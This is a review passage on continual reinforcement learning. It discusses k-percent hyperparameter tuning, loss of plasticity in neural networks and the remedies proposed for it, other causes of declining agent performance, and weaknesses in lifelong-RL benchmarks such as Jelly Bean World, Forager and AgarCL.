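All these measures also depend on the hyperparameters, the settings that a designer chooses before learning starts, such as the step size and the rate of random exploration. DQN has more than 14 of them. Researchers normally try many combinations over the agent's full lifetime and report the results of the best one. The settings are therefore chosen using information about changes that the agent is supposed to handle without foreseeing them.

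Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, propose a stricter procedure for an experiment of n steps:

1. Run every combination of settings for only the first k per cent of the n steps.
2. Choose the best combination by a rule fixed in advance, such as the highest reward in the last tenth of this period.
3. Run new agents with these settings for all n steps, and report their results.

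Researchers tested DQN in a version of Catch, a game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch falling balls on a board of 10 by 5 cells. Every 10,000 steps, two entries in the agent's observation swap places, while the rewards stay the same. Random play catches a fifth of the balls. They tuned DQN on the first 100,000 of 10 million steps, which included 10 of about 1,000 swaps. DQN learned well at first, but its performance collapsed after the tuning period under all three selection rules they used.

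Short trials favour settings that give quick results. In Catch, tuning on 1 per cent of the agent's life gave a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate from tuning on the full life. Short trials also tended to favour less exploration and a shorter warm-up before the first update. Performance improved as the percentage of the life used for tuning grew.

In the Jelly Bean World test, the rewards for some items alternated between −1 and +2 every 150,000 steps. With k at 20, tuning used 300,000 of the 1.5 million steps, so it covered each set of rewards once. The tuned DQN did better than one with default settings at first, but worse over its lifetime. The result was similar for SAC when a simulated four-legged robot had to walk for half a million steps and then run. Tuned on a short period of walking, SAC learned to walk faster than with default settings, but then learned almost nothing about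 running.

A poor score after short tuning shows that the chosen settings stop working over time, but a changing environment may not be the cause. DQN's performance also collapsed in a cart-pole task, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, even though neither the rewards nor the dynamics changed.

The protocol also limits the length of each trial but not the number of trials. The ranges listed for DQN in Catch allow 960 combinations, and Mesbahi and colleagues tried each combination ten times. A full sweep therefore takes 9,600 trials and 960 million steps, or 96 lifetimes. They give a water treatment plant as one example of why their protocol is needed, but nobody could run that many trials in a real plant.

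Later testbeds use parts of this idea. Tang and colleagues tuned their agents on 10 per cent of the run in most of their Forager experiments. Mohamed and colleagues chose settings for AgarCL using a shorter game without rivals. They note that the best settings for 400,000 frames of Atari often differ greatly from those for 200 million, and leave open how to choose settings when a task has no natural length.

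### When a network stops learning

An agent can score worse the longer it trains because its neural network has lost plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Losing plasticity is different from forgetting. Suppose an agent reaches 100 points on task A, trains on task B, and then scores only 20 when it returns to A. If it soon gets back to 100 with more practice, it had only forgotten the task. If its score stops improving at 60, when a newly initialized network would reach 100, it has lost plasticity.

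Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used Switching ALE to demonstrate the problem in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, an improved version of DQN called Rainbow, played each Atari game for 20 million frames before moving to the next, and went through the sequence repeatedly. Rainbow learned less and less on its return visits. The researchers measured its performance while it practised each game, so the decline wasn't a matter of forgetting games it no longer played. They compared it with an idealised agent that received a fresh network at every switch. The evidence comes from only five runs.

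Inside Rainbow's network, fewer units were active and the gradients that drive learning shrank. Most of these networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's input becomes negative for everything the agent sees, its output and gradient are always zero, so ordinary training can't revive it. Abbas and colleagues replaced each output with two, applying ReLU to both the input and its negative. One of the two is active unless the input is exactly zero. This change, called CReLU, helped Rainbow keep learning.

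Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues showed the effect over much longer sequences in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They made thousands of small tasks from the ImageNet collection of photographs, in each of which a network had to tell two kinds of object apart. The tasks stayed equally hard on average. The network classified up to 88 per cent of new images correctly in early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a network with no hidden layers, or worse.

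They then used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change and got worse with each later one. Even when the friction stayed constant, PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. A standard benchmark can therefore reveal loss of plasticity too, because an agent's data change as it learns, but the run has to be long enough. Stopping this one at 3 million steps would have missed the collapse.

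### Replacing idle units

Dohare and colleagues' remedy is continual backpropagation, which adds a small amount of replacement to ordinary training. After every update, it does the following in each hidden layer:

1. It revises a running estimate of each unit's usefulness, u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|, where h is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights w. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 currently contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.
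2. It sets aside units that are too new to judge, since a new unit starts with a usefulness of zero.
3. At a slow, fixed rate, it replaces the least useful of the rest. The replacement gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it doesn't affect what the network computes.

In one image experiment, the method replaced units at a rate of 0.00001 per update, or about one every 200 updates in the last layer, which had 512 units. When combined with a slight penalty on large weights, the method kept the ant improving throughout the constant-friction experiment.

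Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent needs a random ingredient if a network is to stay plastic, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that networks lose plasticity. The penalty on large weights adds no randomness, yet it was enough by itself to keep a network improving over at least 5,000 image tasks. With the ant, the penalty alone made the weights so small that the agent couldn't commit to good behaviour, but continual backpropagation without the penalty was very sensitive to its settings. In Forager, pulling weights towards their starting values, which also adds no randomness, prevented PPO's decline.

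### Competing explanations

*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) reviews several possible causes of plasticity loss besides inactive units, including growing weights, a loss of directions in which training can still improve the network, and an optimiser tuned to old data. For example, Adam, the usual optimiser, divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a slower average of their squares. If gradients have long been 0.01 and jump to 1 when the task changes, the slower average lags behind. With Adam's standard settings, the updates are about 6.5 times their normal size ten steps later, which can damage the network. In Dohare and colleagues' tests, a specially tuned Adam made PPO's decline less severe but did not stop it.

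Researchers have not settled on a cause of loss of plasticity, even in the newest work. *SingularClip* (2026) describes one explanation, that training gets trapped in regions that are hard to leave. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, write that many measurements correlate with loss of plasticity but that nobody has clearly identified its causes. Mesbahi and colleagues found that even these correlations depended on the agent and the environment.

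How well a remedy works also varies between tests and algorithms. Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, worsened the loss of learning ability. Under k-percent tuning, one form of normalisation gave DQN its most reliable results in cart-pole but failed in Jelly Bean World. Pulling weights towards their starting values was the best remedy for DQN in Jelly Bean World, but it made SAC perform worse when the robot had to switch from walking to running. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) instead preserves a group of related policies, so that later learning doesn't have to start from a single network in poor condition.

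### Other reasons for a low score

A decline does not by itself show loss of plasticity, and an agent can have several problems at once. Some further comparisons help to distinguish them:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Forgetting | The agent does badly on an old task but relearns it as well as before |
| Loss of plasticity | A fresh network learns more from the same data |
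| Poor exploration | The agent seldom reaches the places or tries the actions that bring reward |
| Missing memory | Showing the agent the hidden variable raises its score |
| Unstable value estimates | Estimated returns exceed what the rewards allow |
| Poor tuning | Settings chosen over a longer period do much better |

The comparison with a fresh network needs care because a fresh agent also behaves more randomly and so collects different data. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that in reinforcement learning, the ability to learn is confounded with the ability to generate informative data. The two abilities also affect each other. Grieco and colleagues found that the spread of actions in PPO's policy significantly affected how much plasticity the network lost.

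A technique called plasticity injection avoids part of this difficulty. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023), Nikishin, Oh and colleagues freeze the network's learned parameters partway through training and add a second set with fresh values. They also subtract the output of a frozen copy of the new set. The two additions cancel out at first, so the agent's predictions don't change, but it now has fresh parameters to learn with. If its reward then rises, lost plasticity had probably been holding it back. They used this test to identify Atari games in which agents had stopped improving because of lost plasticity. In games where injection made no difference, the cause must have been something else.

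Unstable value estimates are another common cause of failure. Because methods like DQN learn from their own estimates, errors can compound. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, no true return can exceed 100, so an estimate of 1,000 would show that this has happened. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked the largest estimates to detect this instability in environments with random noise. Noise made networks lose plasticity faster, and low plasticity made learning fail more often. In the hardest settings, however, most failures came from unstable estimates.

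In Forager's switching task, a recurrent network helped PPO more than any remedy for lost plasticity, so the main problem was a lack of memory. Methods that protect plasticity barely helped in AgarCL's standard game, so Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the main obstacles there are exploration and linking actions to distant rewards.

### Sudden switches and parallel copies

Most of these tests change the task abruptly because an experimenter has scheduled the change. Liu and Mou examined how this affects the results. In one of their tests, a network had to learn random labels for images, and the labels later changed. In the gradual version, the target for each image moved gradually from its old label to equal probabilities for all labels, and then to the new label. On four sets of image and text tasks, networks lost much less plasticity when the tasks changed gradually. Liu and Mou suggest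 that small changes let the network follow a good solution as it shifts, while a sudden change can leave it stuck with a poor solution to the new task.

Benchmarks with abrupt switches may therefore overstate how quickly networks would lose plasticity in a world that changes slowly. But Liu and Mou tested only supervised learning, where the network doesn't choose its own data. The ant lost plasticity even when the floor's friction stayed constant.

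Training on many copies of an environment at once can have the opposite effect and hide the problem. In *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained PPO on ten Atari games with different numbers of parallel copies. With more copies, the networks scored higher and had fewer inactive units and smaller weights. Even with the same amount of data per update, 128 copies running for 8 steps each did better than 8 copies running for 128 steps each. Training for eight passes over each batch instead of four normally lowered the score, but doubling the number of copies made up for this.

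A high score after parallel training doesn't show that an agent could learn from a single life. Tang and colleagues give the example of a recurrent PPO agent that learned to forage reliably in ForageWorld, a survival game. The agent trained with many parallel copies, and its training also used its true position, which it would not normally observe. Whether parallel training is a fair test depends on the intended use. A robot in one house has a single stream of experience, while a code-completion service like Cursor Tab learns from many users at once.

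### Tests that few people reuse

A test can also be too hard to be useful. All three algorithms failed in AgarCL's full game, so the differences between their scores are little help in predicting which would do best once one of them learned to play. Mohamed and colleagues' smaller games are more informative for now, because only some agents learn them.

Long runs make comparisons less reliable because they limit how many runs researchers can do. A single SAC run in AgarCL takes more than a week, and Mayor and colleagues report two to three days for each of their Atari experiments. Dohare and colleagues were able to do 100 runs of the ant with changing friction, and Tang and colleagues did 30 runs of each algorithm in Forager. With five runs, as in Switching ALE, one unusually good or bad agent can noticeably shift the average.

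Another weakness is that few researchers have used Jelly Bean World. Tang and colleagues knew of only two later papers that had used it, and they missed at least one, by Steinparz and colleagues in 2022. Even three is very few for a testbed published in 2020. Tang and colleagues partly blame its slow speed and growing memory use. Many researchers instead add a hidden change to an existing environment for a single paper, and often nobody uses the result again. The researchers who propose a remedy then also choose the task, the kind of change and the interval between changes, and no one else checks whether the remedy works under other choices.

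Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, respond to this problem by testing remedies in several environments and under several kinds of change. Behdin and colleagues call the lack of good benchmarks one of the main barriers to research on continual reinforcement learning. They want a simulated world rich enough that a larger agent always does better than a smaller one and no finite agent can ever stop learning. None of the tests in the table has been shown to meet that standard.
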